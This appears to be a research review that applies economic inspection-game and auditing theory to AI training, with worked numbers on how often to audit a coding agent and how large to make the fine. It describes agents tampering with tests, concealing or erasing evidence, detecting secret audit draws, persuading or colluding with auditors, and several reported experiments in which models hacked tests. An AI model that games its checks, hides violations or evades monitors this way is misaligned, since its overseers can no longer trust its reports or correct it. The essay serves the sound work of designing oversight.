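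The same thing can happen in training. Suppose the developers of the coding agent set a fine of 3 and audit exactly 8 reported passes per 100 attempts. When the agent is honest, it reports 60 passes, so the audit rate is 13%, above the 10% needed for deterrence. When it tampers in every attempt, it reports 100 passes and the rate falls to 8%. Training moves the policy back towards honest work if it tampers in less than 50% of attempts, but towards more tampering if it exceeds that level. Developers can avoid this by fixing the audit rate instead of the number of audits, if they can do the extra audits when reported passes increase.

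### The inspection game

In the farmer's loan, if the investor inspects at random and at the right rate, the farmer claims a bad harvest only when there was one. The investor then knows what an inspection would find, so paying 10 for it would be a waste. But if the investor stops inspecting, the farmer will claim a bad harvest every year. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, adds that a promise to inspect at random is hard to enforce. Nobody can easily tell whether an investor skipped an inspection at random or to save money.

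Game theorists call this an inspection game. Without commitment, the farmer and the investor both have to act unpredictably. The investor still inspects half of the claims, which leaves the farmer indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The farmer lies just often enough for an inspection to break even. Exposing a lie brings the investor 80 more than accepting it, and an inspection costs 10, so one claim in eight must be false. This means the farmer lies about one good harvest in seven. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, a study of insurance, likewise finds that policyholders sometimes lie when the insurer cannot commit to an audit strategy.

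The auditor may only have to commit to an inspection policy. In *Costly state verification with ex post participation*, Ahmadzadeh (2023) found that, in a setting without payments, a principal who commits only to this policy does as well as one who commits to the whole arrangement, if inspection is not too expensive.

Agarwal and colleagues, whose deterrence margin applied Becker's model to a pair of language models, treated the auditor as a player with rewards of its own. The solver behaves well with probability *a*, and the auditor checks its response with probability *q*. Misbehaving gains the solver an amount Ω, and a failed audit lowers its reward from *r_A* to *r_M*. The solver is indifferent when the expected loss equals the gain:

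q(r_A − r_M) = Ω

The auditor pays *r_audit* for each audit. It earns *r_catch* if the response was bad and loses *r_fp* if the response was good. Its average payoff from an audit is therefore

(1 − a)·r_catch − a·r_fp − r_audit

Setting this to zero makes the auditor indifferent too, and the two conditions together give the only equilibrium in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour:

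a* = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

q* = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

For the coding agent, Ω is 0.4 and a fine of 3 makes *r_A* − *r_M* equal to 4, so the auditor checks 10% of responses. If the auditor gains 1 for catching misconduct, loses 0.1 per audit and loses nothing more for checking good work, the agent misbehaves 10% of the time. Raising the fine to 39 reduces the share of responses checked to 1%, but the agent still misbehaves 10% of the time.

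Agarwal and colleagues trace this result, known as the paradox of penalties, to George Tsebelis's work of 1989 and 1990. The solver's penalty affects only how much auditing is needed to keep the solver indifferent, while the amount of misconduct depends on what makes an audit worthwhile to the auditor. In this example, raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 10 would reduce misconduct from 10% to 1%. The paradox also requires that the auditor gain nothing from the penalty. An investor who collected a larger fine from a lying farmer would have more reason to inspect, and the farmer would lie less often.

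In both this model and that of Das and colleagues, a larger penalty leads to fewer audits. But their auditor can commit to an audit rate just above the threshold, so nobody lies. Without that commitment, some misconduct has to remain, because the auditor would stop auditing if there were none.

Real players may not settle at this equilibrium. Laboratory experiments cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that harsher punishment reduced inspection, as the model predicts, but also discouraged offenders more than the model predicts. Two AI models that learn together may never settle, because if the solver behaves well, training teaches the auditor to stop checking. The solver then learns to misbehave, and the auditor learns to check again.

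### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues tried to manage this problem by changing the rewards during training. Their two models, a solver and an auditor, both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model for programming. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote code or abstained. The auditor then either wrote a single test meant to expose a bug or declined to flag the code. Prepared tests established whether the code was correct. After every 75 training steps for each model, a control program chose one of eight reward schemes, favouring those that had recently produced good results on separate problems.

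The main measure was the "hallucination" rate, defined here as the share of all samples in which the solver submitted wrong code. It fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The best of three comparison runs, which kept one reward scheme throughout, ended at 59.8%, the baseline for the reported 52% reduction. The other two, one with simple right-or-wrong rewards and one with no auditor in training, ended at 60.8% and 62.2%. The researchers ran each version only once, so they cannot say how much of the difference was due to chance.

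A solver can also lower this rate by submitting less code. In a separate test without an auditor in training, a reward of 0.1 for abstaining reduced the rate to 1%, but only because the solver abstained on 97.5% of samples. In the main run, by contrast, the solver abstained mostly on problems it could not solve. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it had skipped, 86% of its answers were wrong, compared with 58% over all problems. On a different set of programming problems, its hallucination rate was 56.8%, compared with 84% for the run with right-or-wrong rewards, although it solved fewer problems overall because it abstained so often. These experiments did not measure tampering, since the solver could not alter the prepared tests.

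The comparison run with a constant reward scheme bears more directly on commitment, because its auditor effectively stopped auditing. Partway through training, it declined to flag the code 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correct solutions becoming common, which left the auditor with too little to gain. That can be only part of the explanation, because at the end of the run the solver was still submitting wrong code in about 60% of samples on the separate problems. The reward scheme also gave the auditor a reason not to flag code. It earned 1 for exposing a bug, but lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable test, and there was no penalty for leaving bad code unflagged.

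### Commitment by script

A training script can supply the commitment that the auditor in that run lacked. For example, a script could draw a random number for each reported pass and start an audit whenever the number is below 0.1. It would keep doing this through the last step, even if the previous thousand audits found nothing, because the rule does not depend on an audit's cost or what it might find. Developers can then raise the fine and audit less without tampering returning, as in the model of Das and colleagues. If the script also logs its random draws, outsiders can check later that nobody skipped an audit, which answers Pollrich's worry about enforcement.

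This works only for the decisions that the script makes. A script can send an episode to a human reviewer but cannot make the reviewer look at it carefully. Developers who see a long clean record may lower the audit rate for the next training run, and then they are playing the inspection game themselves. If the auditor is a model whose training rewards it for saving effort, its audit rate can drift towards zero while the rest of the script stays the same. Developers can prevent that drift by not training the auditor model during the run, but then the auditor does not improve as the agent does.

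Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to discourage a learning auditor from leaving errors unflagged. The auditor uses few resources to check each of the solver's answers and flags those it classifies as wrong. A judge that takes more resources to run reviews all flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. The script draws this sample after the solver and auditor have finished, so neither's output can depend on which unflagged answers are selected. When the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both the solver and the auditor can lose reward, so an auditor that never flags anything would still face penalties.

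The economist David Rahman showed in 2012 that an employer can keep a monitor attentive by occasionally arranging violations for the monitor to find. Developers could do the same for human reviewers by mixing in episodes that the developers had falsified, so that reviewers would still have something to find after the agent stopped tampering.

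## Theory of concealment and of auditors that can be fooled

A script can guarantee that an audit takes place, but not that the auditor reaches the right verdict. Auditors overlook well-hidden tampering and sometimes mistake unusual but correct code for a trick. An agent that benefits from these mistakes may also learn to cause them, by hiding what it did or influencing the auditor. Developers then need more audits to deter tampering, and in some cases no number of audits is enough.

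### Audits that are sometimes wrong

Let *d*, the detection probability, be the chance that an audit of a falsified pass recognises it as falsified. Let *f*, the false alarm rate, be the chance that an audit of an honest pass wrongly condemns it. Tampering now loses its reward only if developers audit the pass and the auditor also recognises the tampering. On average it earns

1 − p·d·(1 + F)

Honest work succeeds with probability *s*, but some honest passes lose their reward too. Honest work therefore earns

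s·(1 − p·f·(1 + F))

Tampering does not pay when it earns no more than honest work, which means

p(1 + F)(d − s·f) ≥ 1 − s

In the running example, where *s* is 0.6 and the fine is 3, a perfect auditor has to check 10% of passes, while one that recognises only a quarter of falsified passes has to check 40%. If it also condemns 5% of honest passes, the required rate rises to about 45%. Without a fine, such an auditor cannot deter tampering even by checking every pass, because tampering still earns 0.75.

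| Detection probability *d* | False alarm rate *f* | Audit rate with no fine | With a fine of 3 | With a fine of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 0 | none is enough | 40% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | none is enough | 45% | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 0 | none is enough | none is enough | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | none is enough | none is enough | 50% |

A large fine can make up for a weak auditor as long as false alarms are rare. In the last row of the table, honest work and tampering both earn 0 on average, the same as failing, so training would no longer favour solving the task. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which models people who game automated decisions, likewise finds that false positives reduce the benefit of auditing.

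If *d* is smaller than *s*·*f*, auditing more often or raising the fine makes tampering more attractive. Suppose the agent succeeds honestly 90% of the time, and the auditor flags 25% of falsified passes but also 30% of honest ones. If every pass were audited, an honest agent would be fined 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3) and a tampering agent 25% of the time.

Developers can easily overestimate *d*, the share of falsified passes that their auditor recognises when it checks them. If they believe the auditor is perfect, they will audit 10% of passes with a fine of 3. If it actually recognises only a quarter of the falsified passes it checks, tampering earns 0.9.

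### Visible and hidden tampering

An agent may have several ways to tamper, some much easier to recognise than others. Suppose auditors recognise an overwritten test file 90% of the time but a subtler method only 5% of the time. If developers audit 30% of passes and set a fine of 3, overwriting the test file earns −0.08 on average and the subtler method earns 0.94, compared with 0.6 for honest work. Training then eliminates the overwriting and makes the subtler method more common. Even if developers audited every pass, the subtler method would still earn 0.8 with this fine, more than honest work.

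The audit record meanwhile improves. Suppose the agent starts with a little of each kind of tampering and later uses only the hidden kind:

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with visible tampering | 10% | 0% |
| Attempts with hidden tampering | 10% | 50% |
| Honest attempts | 80% | 50% |
| Audited passes that auditors condemn | 14% | 3% |
| Passes that are really false | 29% | 63% |
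| Attempts that accomplish the task | 48% | 30% |

Developers who know that their auditor misses some tampering might estimate the share of false passes by dividing the share of passes the auditor condemns by its detection probability. This works early in training, when auditors recognise 47.5% of all tampering and condemn 14% of passes, which gives an estimate of about 29%. If developers use the same detection probability later, they will estimate that about 7% of passes are false, when the true share is 63%.

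*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes this situation with what it calls a detection frontier:

φ(r) = min{d(a) : r(a) ≥ r}

Here *a* is a strategy, *r(a)* is the reward it obtains and *d(a)* is the chance that the evaluator detects it. The frontier gives the lowest detection probability at which an agent can obtain a reward of at least *r*. In the coding example, only tampering can guarantee a reported pass, so the frontier value for a reward of 1 is 0.05. Even if auditors could recognise every overwritten test file, the frontier value would still be 0.05. The paper uses the model to organise its observations of research agents and does not fit it to the data.

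In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove, under five assumptions, that an optimised agent will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation does not cover.

Offenders can also invent new methods after a penalty. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* models a firm that, once caught, can pay to redesign its violation so that the regulator has to discover it again. If penalties are limited, the firm may keep doing this indefinitely. Investing more in monitoring ends the cycle only above a certain level. Below that level, the regulator may catch more versions of the violation without reducing the harm. A developer who keeps finding new tricks in audits could be in the same position as that regulator.

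### When the agent can pay to conceal

Hiding a violation usually takes some effort. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that when offenders can spend resources on avoiding detection, that spending can make a fine below the maximum the best one.

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. It begins with the July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI evaluation compromised systems at Hugging Face. In the paper's model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much to conceal, for example by rewriting the record of the commands it ran. The provider, which writes the agent's training objective, commits in advance to a lottery that picks the evaluator and to a scale of sanctions. The agent knows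 the odds and chooses whatever has the best expected outcome for itself. The provider does not know exactly which kind of agent, or "type" in economics, it faces.

In the coding agent example, suppose auditors recognise unconcealed tampering 90% of the time, and the agent can lower this to 30% with effort that reduces its reward by 0.2. With a fine of 3, tampering earns 1 − 3.6*p* without concealment and 0.8 − 1.2*p* with it. Concealment becomes worthwhile once developers audit more than 8.3% of passes. At an audit rate of 8%, the agent tampers openly and developers catch 7.2% of its tampering. At 10%, it conceals its tampering and they catch only 3%.

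Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing deters some misconduct but increases concealment by the agents that continue. The chance of catching those agents can therefore fall as audits increase, and the harm they do to third parties can rise. Larger fines have a similar effect in the coding example. If developers audit 5% of passes, the agent starts to conceal its tampering when the fine exceeds about 5.7 but keeps tampering until the fine reaches about 12.3.

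To find a sufficient audit rate, Gans and Holden consider every level of concealment. They divide the agent's gain from the violation, minus the cost of hiding it, by the detection probability that remains. The largest of these ratios, divided by the sanction, is the required rate:

p ≥ max[(gain − cost of concealment) / remaining detection probability] / sanction

The coding agent gains 0.4 by tampering. The ratio is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 without concealment and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 with it. Dividing these ratios by the sanction of 4 (the lost reward plus the fine) shows that concealment raises the share of passes developers have to audit from 11.1% to 16.7%. With a fine of 39, auditing 1.7% of passes would be enough even with concealment.

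Rare audits can therefore still deter every type of agent if three conditions hold. Some evidence must survive whatever the agent does to conceal the violation, the agent must be unable to learn before it acts whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to impose a sanction greater than the loss of the task's reward. A developer who writes the reward function can normally meet the third condition.

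Suppose instead that the agent can erase all the evidence, also at a cost of 0.2. Tampering then earns 0.8 however often developers audit and however large the fine, because an audit finds nothing. In the formula, the remaining detection probability is zero and the ratio is infinite. Gans and Holden prove that no audit rate or sanction can deter every type when erasing the evidence costs less than the gain from the violation.

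Developers then have to change something other than the audits. They can store records where the agent cannot alter them, so that some evidence survives, or remove the easiest ways to erase it. If erasing evidence reduced the coding agent's net reward by more than 0.4, tampering and erasing the evidence would earn less than honest work.

They can also reduce what the agent gains by tampering, for instance by giving credit for stopping. If the coding agent received 0.5 for honestly reporting that it had failed, honest work would average 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, as much as tampering and erasing the evidence. This is harder to arrange for difficult tasks. With an honest success rate of 5%, the credit would have to be about 0.79, so an agent that gave up immediately would receive almost as much as the 0.8 average of one that did its best. Agarwal and colleagues found that a reward of just 0.1 for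 abstaining led their solver to abstain on nearly every problem.

If an agent gets no credit for stopping, and the worst penalty for cheating is losing the task's reward, it loses nothing by cheating on a task it cannot complete honestly. Gans and Holden show that a costless attempt to cheat is then never worse than stopping, and is strictly better unless detection is certain.

After a violation, the provider may want the agent to stop and disclose what it did. Reducing the fine for disclosure encourages this, but it also weakens deterrence of the original violation. Gans and Holden find that encouraging disclosure and deterring violations can require incompatible fines. A separate, larger sanction for continuing can reconcile the two aims, provided that the agent would find it difficult to continue without leaving evidence.

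They also consider making agents averse to variable scores. A cautious agent values a gamble on an unreliable evaluator less, although it may conceal more if it takes the gamble anyway. Enough caution deters an exploit only if the exploit's score, minus what the agent loses by concealing it, is lower than the score for authorised work under the evaluator that would expose the exploit. Caution does not help when the agent can easily erase the evidence, because no evaluator gives the exploit a bad score.

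The cost of concealment may be the weakest part of the theory as applied to AI. Gans and Holden point out that an agent can conceal using the provider's computing resources, at no cost to itself. If the coding agent could lower detection to 30% at no cost, developers with a fine of 3 would have to audit 33% of passes instead of 16.7%. They also warn that a nominal sanction need not change how the agent ranks its actions, so announcing a fine of 39 may not deter it.

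### Keeping the draw secret

Suppose the training script decides before each attempt whether to audit it, and the agent can find out at a cost of 0.1. The agent will work honestly when an audit is coming and tamper when it is not. On average it earns

0.6p + 1·(1 − p) − 0.1 = 0.9 − 0.4p

This is more than the 0.6 from honest work unless developers audit at least 75% of passes. If finding out costs 0.02, they must audit at least 95%. The fine does not appear in the calculation because the agent never has to pay it. Gans and Holden prove more generally that the required audit rate has a minimum that larger sanctions cannot lower. Rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable, since an agent that knows which 1% of passes will be audited can tamper safely with the other 99%.

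A leaked draw also invalidates the developers' estimate of how much tampering occurs. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, analyse audits that estimate how often a deployed agent attempts a violation. Let μ₁ be the rate of attempts in episodes that the draw selects for audit and μ₀ the rate in the others. Inverse-propensity weighting, which normally makes a random sample right on average, gives an estimate of μ₁. The true rate is *p*μ₁ + (1 − *p*)μ₀, so the estimate is too low by

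(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁)

If the agent cannot detect the draw, the two rates are equal and the error disappears. In a constructed simulation with an audit rate of 20%, Zhu and colleagues gave an adversary advance knowledge of every draw. The adversary attempted a violation in 79.2% of 500 episodes, but the rate estimated from the audits was 0.0%, with a 95% upper limit of about 6%.

Auditing more episodes is a poor remedy when the agent can tell which ones will be audited. If it can always tell, keeping the worst possible error to five percentage points requires auditing 95% of episodes. A larger sample does not help either, because it narrows the uncertainty range around a wrong estimate. By Zhu and colleagues' approximation, when an agent attempted violations 7.5 percentage points more often in unaudited episodes, the upper limit of that range became unreliable after about 1,600 episodes.

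That gap came from an experiment with a real language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which followed a planted instruction to behave differently when it saw an audit notice. The notice revealed the draw completely, but the model exploited the notice far less than the simulated adversary did. Zhu and colleagues did not establish that a language model would exploit a leak without such an instruction.

Developers can avoid the problem by making the draw after the agent can no longer change its work, so that nothing it learns afterward can affect that episode. This is usually easy in training, where the script can wait until an attempt ends. Some audits have to start earlier, for example when the evidence will not be kept. The episode must then look the same to the agent whether or not an audit is under way, including in details that nobody intended as a signal.

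The party being checked must also be unable to repeat the random draw that selects the sample. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) considers someone who commits to a body of work before an audit selects a sample of it. If the audit catches a bad item 10% of the time, a sanction of nine times the gain is enough to deter cheating. But someone who can secretly try five independent draws and present the best one is caught only if all five would have exposed the bad item. The chance of that is 1 in 100,000, so the sanction would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

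Secrecy can be useful in tests before deployment as well. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* considers an AI that cannot tell whether a task is real or part of a test. A misaligned AI may then reveal itself in a test it mistakes for real work, or behave well in real work it mistakes for a test. However, *Audit Evasion*, a study of organisations that discover a problem and work to hide it, finds that in some cases the auditor should audit on a schedule fixed in advance rather than by surprise.

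### Auditors with interests of their own

So far the auditor has made mistakes but has not profited from them. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied an auditor that can profit. In his model, a principal hires a supervisor to report on an agent. In one example, the agent is a worker who makes pieces that may be faulty, and the supervisor is a production engineer who examines a sample. The principal sees only that the pieces arrived, and the engineer can hide faults by forging evidence.

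If the principal can observe every payment between the principal, the engineer and the worker, the engineer can receive a fixed wage and has no reason to lie, and the worker's pay can depend on the engineer's report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer can report fewer faults and the two can share the extra pay. In this extreme case, the engineer's reports are worthless and the principal would do better to hire nobody. If the principal can observe some outcome related to quality, however, tying the engineer's pay to it restores part of the incentive to report honestly.

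Tirole expects most hidden transfers to take forms other than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French organisations, in which foremen generally sided with their workers and withheld information from management. Long relationships make such coalitions easier to sustain, which Tirole gives as a reason why firms use outside consultants and governments move civil servants between posts.

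*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) found that harsher punishment makes collusion harder to prevent, because a manager who faces a larger penalty can offer the auditor a larger bribe. For the coding agent, a cleared pass is worth 1 + *F* more than an exposed one, so it would give up to 4 for the auditor's silence with a fine of 3, and up to 40 with a fine of 39. Cutting the audit rate from 10% to 1% and raising the fine to compensate therefore increases the incentive to corrupt each audit tenfold. Kofman and Lawarree conclude that maximum deterrence is not desirable even when punishments are unlimited and audits cost nothing.

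Kofman and Lawarree also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are costly but do not collude. External auditors can still depend on the people they inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors.

Preventing all collusion may cost more than it is worth. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) models a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, and so has to reward both for refusing bribes if it wants to prevent collusion. If it tolerates collusion, the dishonest auditors weaken deterrence. Suppose one auditor in ten would clear the coding agent's tampering and the rest would always report it. If the fine is 3, developers could offset this by raising the audit rate from 10% to 11.1%.

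An auditor can also help with concealment by not looking for problems. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between agreements to misreport what the supervisor found and payments to the supervisor not to monitor. In AI training, developers could create either problem by accident. If they reward a solver and an auditor together whenever the solver's work passes and the audit doesn't overturn the result, both gain when the auditor skips the check or doesn't report a problem it found. Rewarding the auditor separately removes this shared incentive.

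Persuasion can have the same effect as a bribe. In an informal experiment described in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an AI auditor correctly found that some documents did not fully support their conclusion. When the audited model replied that its decision was reasonable because it had disclosed the weakness, the auditor changed its verdict to compliant in one case in eight. Developers can let an auditor examine a model's work without letting the model argue about the verdict, although the work itself may contain persuasive comments.

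### Auditing the auditor

An unreliable auditor can be kept careful by checking some of its verdicts, but the penalty this requires grows as tampering becomes rarer. Suppose an auditor saves 0.1 in effort by clearing a pass without examining it, and 1% of the passes sent to it are false. A second auditor, which is always right, re-examines 10% of the passes that the first one cleared. If the first auditor clears everything unread, the second exposes it about once in 1,000 audits, so the penalty has to be at least 100 to make careful work worthwhile.

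Planted falsifications, the remedy related to Rahman's work, make this much easier. If 5% of the passes sent to the auditor are fakes made by the developers, an auditor that clears everything is wrong at least 5% of the time. The developers can detect its errors on the fakes without a second audit, because they know which passes they falsified. A penalty of 2 is then enough. The auditor must not be able to recognise the fakes, or it will examine only those carefully. The draw has to stay secret from both the auditor and the agent.

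Planted cases also provide an estimate of *d*, but only for the kinds of tampering that developers think to plant. In the earlier example, an auditor tested on overwritten test files would catch 90% of them but still miss the agent's subtler method 95% of the time. Poor results can also be ambiguous. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models an AI agent that can conceal a capability but cannot fake one. Under that assumption, an auditor that finds a planted falsification has shown that it can, but one that misses it may be either unable or unwilling to find it.

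Several auditors can detect more tampering than a single auditor if they notice different things. Suppose ten auditors examine each selected pass, and each has an independent 5% chance of recognising hidden tampering. Together they recognise 40% of it. At an audit rate of 30% and a fine of 3, the average reward for hidden tampering falls from 0.94 to 0.52, below the 0.6 for honest work. Ten copies of one model that all miss the same cases would still recognise only 5%.

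Even the independent auditors would fail if each also had a 5% false alarm rate and one objection were enough to reject a pass. They would reject 40% of honest passes, and honest work would earn only 0.31. Developers would do better to check a pass more carefully after an objection than to reject it immediately.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a general form of this argument. An evaluator can certify only differences it can detect, and adding a monitor helps only if it can distinguish cases that no existing monitor can. A pass from an evaluator that is too coarse looks the same as a pass from an adequate one. Checking the evaluator requires a sharper one with its own limits, so Mahran concludes that the regress has "no privileged end point". Hall and Thompson (2026) raise the same problem in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. Human investigators needed AI to read the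 records of other AI agents and could not be sure that it was reporting them accurately.

The main difficulty with auditing the audits is that auditors at each level have to recognise what the level below missed, and at some point developers run out of better judges. The number of checks is a smaller problem. If developers audit 10% of passes and re-examine 10% of those audits, the second level covers only 1% of passes, and a third level at the same rate would cover 0.1%.

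Developers can use a shorter chain of auditors if the final check does not depend on anyone's judgement, as when they run a sorting program on fresh inputs, though this shows only that the program works on those inputs. The last auditor of a long research report may be an expert who can be fooled in the same way as the first. A longer chain then adds little unless someone can repeat the experiments.

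## Learning theory: what an audit changes in a policy update

During training, an audit can act only on behaviour that occurs, and only through the update that follows. This is because the policy, unlike the offender in Becker's model, doesn't weigh the odds of an audit before deciding whether to cheat.

### Updates instead of decisions

Suppose a single number θ, the log-odds of tampering, controls the probability *t* that the coding agent tampers. Training by gradient ascent moves a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. It changes θ at a rate of

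t(1 − t) · [0.4 − p(1 + F)]

The bracket is the average reward for tampering minus the 0.6 for honest work. It is negative whenever the audit rate is above Becker's threshold, so training and calculation both favor honest work at those rates. The factor *t*(1 − *t*), which has no counterpart in Becker's model, makes the speed of learning depend on how often the policy already tampers. With a fine of 3 and an audit rate of 15%, the bracket is −0.2. A calculating agent that learned of this rule would stop tampering at once. Under training, θ falls at a rate of 0.05 if the policy tampers in half of its attempts, at 0.002 if it tampers in 1% of them, and not at all if it never tampers.

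If new tasks later lead a previously honest policy to tamper, its first false pass has an 85% chance of escaping an audit, and training will then reinforce the tampering. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the training of two language models, describes precautions against hacks that a policy discovers partway through training. The developers removed shortcuts before training but continued to audit records of the agents' work throughout, because a changing policy may find shortcuts that the earlier screening missed. They also set the reward for each confirmed hack to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, though this figure excludes any undetected hacks.

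Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it and does not automatically become something the agent wants. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, which strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and grabbing rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button produces the reward, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to press it. By the same reasoning, unlike Becker's offender, a coding agent that earned its rewards through honest work would not start tampering just because the audits ended with its training.

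Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning ends with the policy that earns the most reward, which is also what a calculating agent would choose. Turner points out that under such a guarantee, an agent would have to travel across the world for a drug if the drug's reward were high enough. Real agents avoid this because they never try most of the actions open to them. Training comes closest to the calculating agent's choice when the policy keeps trying every relevant behaviour, the audit rule stays the same and training lasts long enough for chance variation to average out. A policy can easily stumble on editing a test file, so Becker's threshold should be a fair guide to that behaviour. It is a poorer guide to an elaborate deception that the policy would almost never produce by chance.

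### Models that know about the audit

Turner's essay did not analyse language models, which have usually been trained on text about rewards and audits before reinforcement learning begins. Their prompts may also describe the audit rule. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as strengthening any internal pattern that produces rewarded behaviour, and several patterns can do this. One version of the coding agent might do its tasks properly out of habit. Another might seek reward, and do them properly because it believes tampering would earn less reward under audits.

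The two versions behave identically while the audits continue. If a prompt announced that the audits had stopped, only the reward-seeker would start tampering. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that models that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results after deployment. Developers can try to tell the versions apart by credibly offering a high reward for behaviour they don't want, because a reward-seeker will accept the offer.

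Experiments with announced reviews give mixed evidence that models weigh the risk of being caught. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so every pass was a hack. The model hacked 22 of 60 tasks without a notice, 8 when the prompt announced an AI reviewer, and 6 when it announced a human one. But telling the model not to special-case the tests, without mentioning an observer, reduced the number to 1. In another test, the prompt said that the session was recorded but offered a second tool described as unrecorded. The model hacked 4 tasks and wrote none of the hacks with the second tool, although a model trying to avoid detection would have used it. With so few hacks, the test could have missed a modest shift toward that tool.

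In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) told agents that a human auditor would review every file change. Across the five models in their registered test, the notice had no statistically significant effect on hacking after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.6 hacked 97% of tasks without the notice and 75% with it, while DeepSeek and Qwen models hardly changed. Of two models added later, Kimi K3 hacked 57 of 60 tasks without the notice and 26 with it, and Gemini 3.6 Flash hacked every task in both conditions. Kimi's reasoning discussed whether somebody would notice in 72% of its hacks, a far higher share than for any other model.

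Here too, a plain instruction did more than the threat of an audit. When the prompt said that the specification took priority over the tests and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models hacked any of 280 tasks. *CheatBench* (2026), which compares cheating across AI agents, found no less cheating in episodes where an agent voiced suspicion that someone was testing its honesty. None of these experiments trained the models or carried out a penalty, so they show how finished models respond to a warning. Several models ignored the warning, so developers can't rely on announcing an audit rate instead of catching hacks during training.

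### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues analyse policy updates without assuming anything about the policy's motives. They sort responses into three groups. Correct responses, with probability *G*, accomplish the task and pass the cheap check. Hacks, with probability *H*, pass without accomplishing the task. Rejected responses, with probability *N*, fail the check. The analysis assumes that the check never rejects a correct response. A response earns 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise, so the average reward equals the acceptance rate *A* = *G* + *H*. The hacked share *q* = *H*/*A* is the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks.

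Correctness is then *G* = *A*(1 − *q*). Writing a prime for a rate of change,

G′ = (1 − q)·A′ − A·q′

The first term is the correctness gained as more responses pass, and the second is the correctness lost as hacks take up more of the passes. Moya and colleagues prove that somewhere in a training run reward rises while correctness falls if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment:

A·q′ > (1 − q)·A′

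In the running example, the policy tampers in 10% of attempts, the acceptance rate is 64%, and hacks make up 16% of the passes. If tampering rises by one percentage point, acceptance rises by 0.4 points. That would raise correctness by 0.34 points if the mix of passes stayed the same, but the larger share of hacks lowers it by 0.94 points, so correctness falls by 0.6 points overall.

Tampering spreads in that example because it earns more on average than honest work. Moya and colleagues show that hacks can spread even when a correct response earns the same. Their simplest case is a policy that chooses among three responses, one from each group, with a separate parameter for each. The logarithm of *H*/*G* changes at a rate of (1 − *A*)(*H* − *G*), so whichever of the two accepted responses is already more common gains on the other. If the policy gives the hack 40% of the time and the correct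 response 20%, the logarithm rises at a rate of 0.08.

A calculating agent that could choose freely between these two responses would be indifferent, and any expected penalty for the hack would make it choose the correct one. Under training, an average penalty of *m* changes the rate at which hacks gain on correct responses to 0.08 − 0.32*m*. Hacks therefore keep gaining unless *m* exceeds 0.25, which requires an audit rate above 6.25% when the fine is 3. A smaller penalty also eventually lets correct responses gain on hacks, once rejected responses have nearly disappeared, but a real training run may end before then.

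A neural network's parameters affect many responses at once, so an update meant for one group also moves the others. For each group, let *v* be the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. Moya and colleagues prove that the hacked share grows when

(v_H − v_G)·(v_G − v_N) + q·|v_H − v_G|² > 0

The second term, which they call hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the passes, so training pushes harder towards hacks when they are more common.

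The first term is leakage from correctness to hacks. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. For instance, training might teach the coding agent to read the tests closely, which helps it write correct code but may help even more with code that satisfies only those tests. Leakage can also be negative, as when training mainly improves the agent's understanding of the problem and correct solutions become more likely relative to both failures and hacks.

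Moya and colleagues calculated both terms in a simulation with eight prompts, each with 16 possible responses from every group. The acceptance rate started at two-thirds.

| Hacked share at the start | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2 | 1 | fell |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | rose |
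| 30% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | rose briefly, then fell |

The three runs that began with a hacked share of 30% had the same accepted responses and differed only in the rejected ones. Developers therefore cannot tell from the number of hacks alone whether hacking will spread. The two terms also change during training, so their sum at the start may not hold later.

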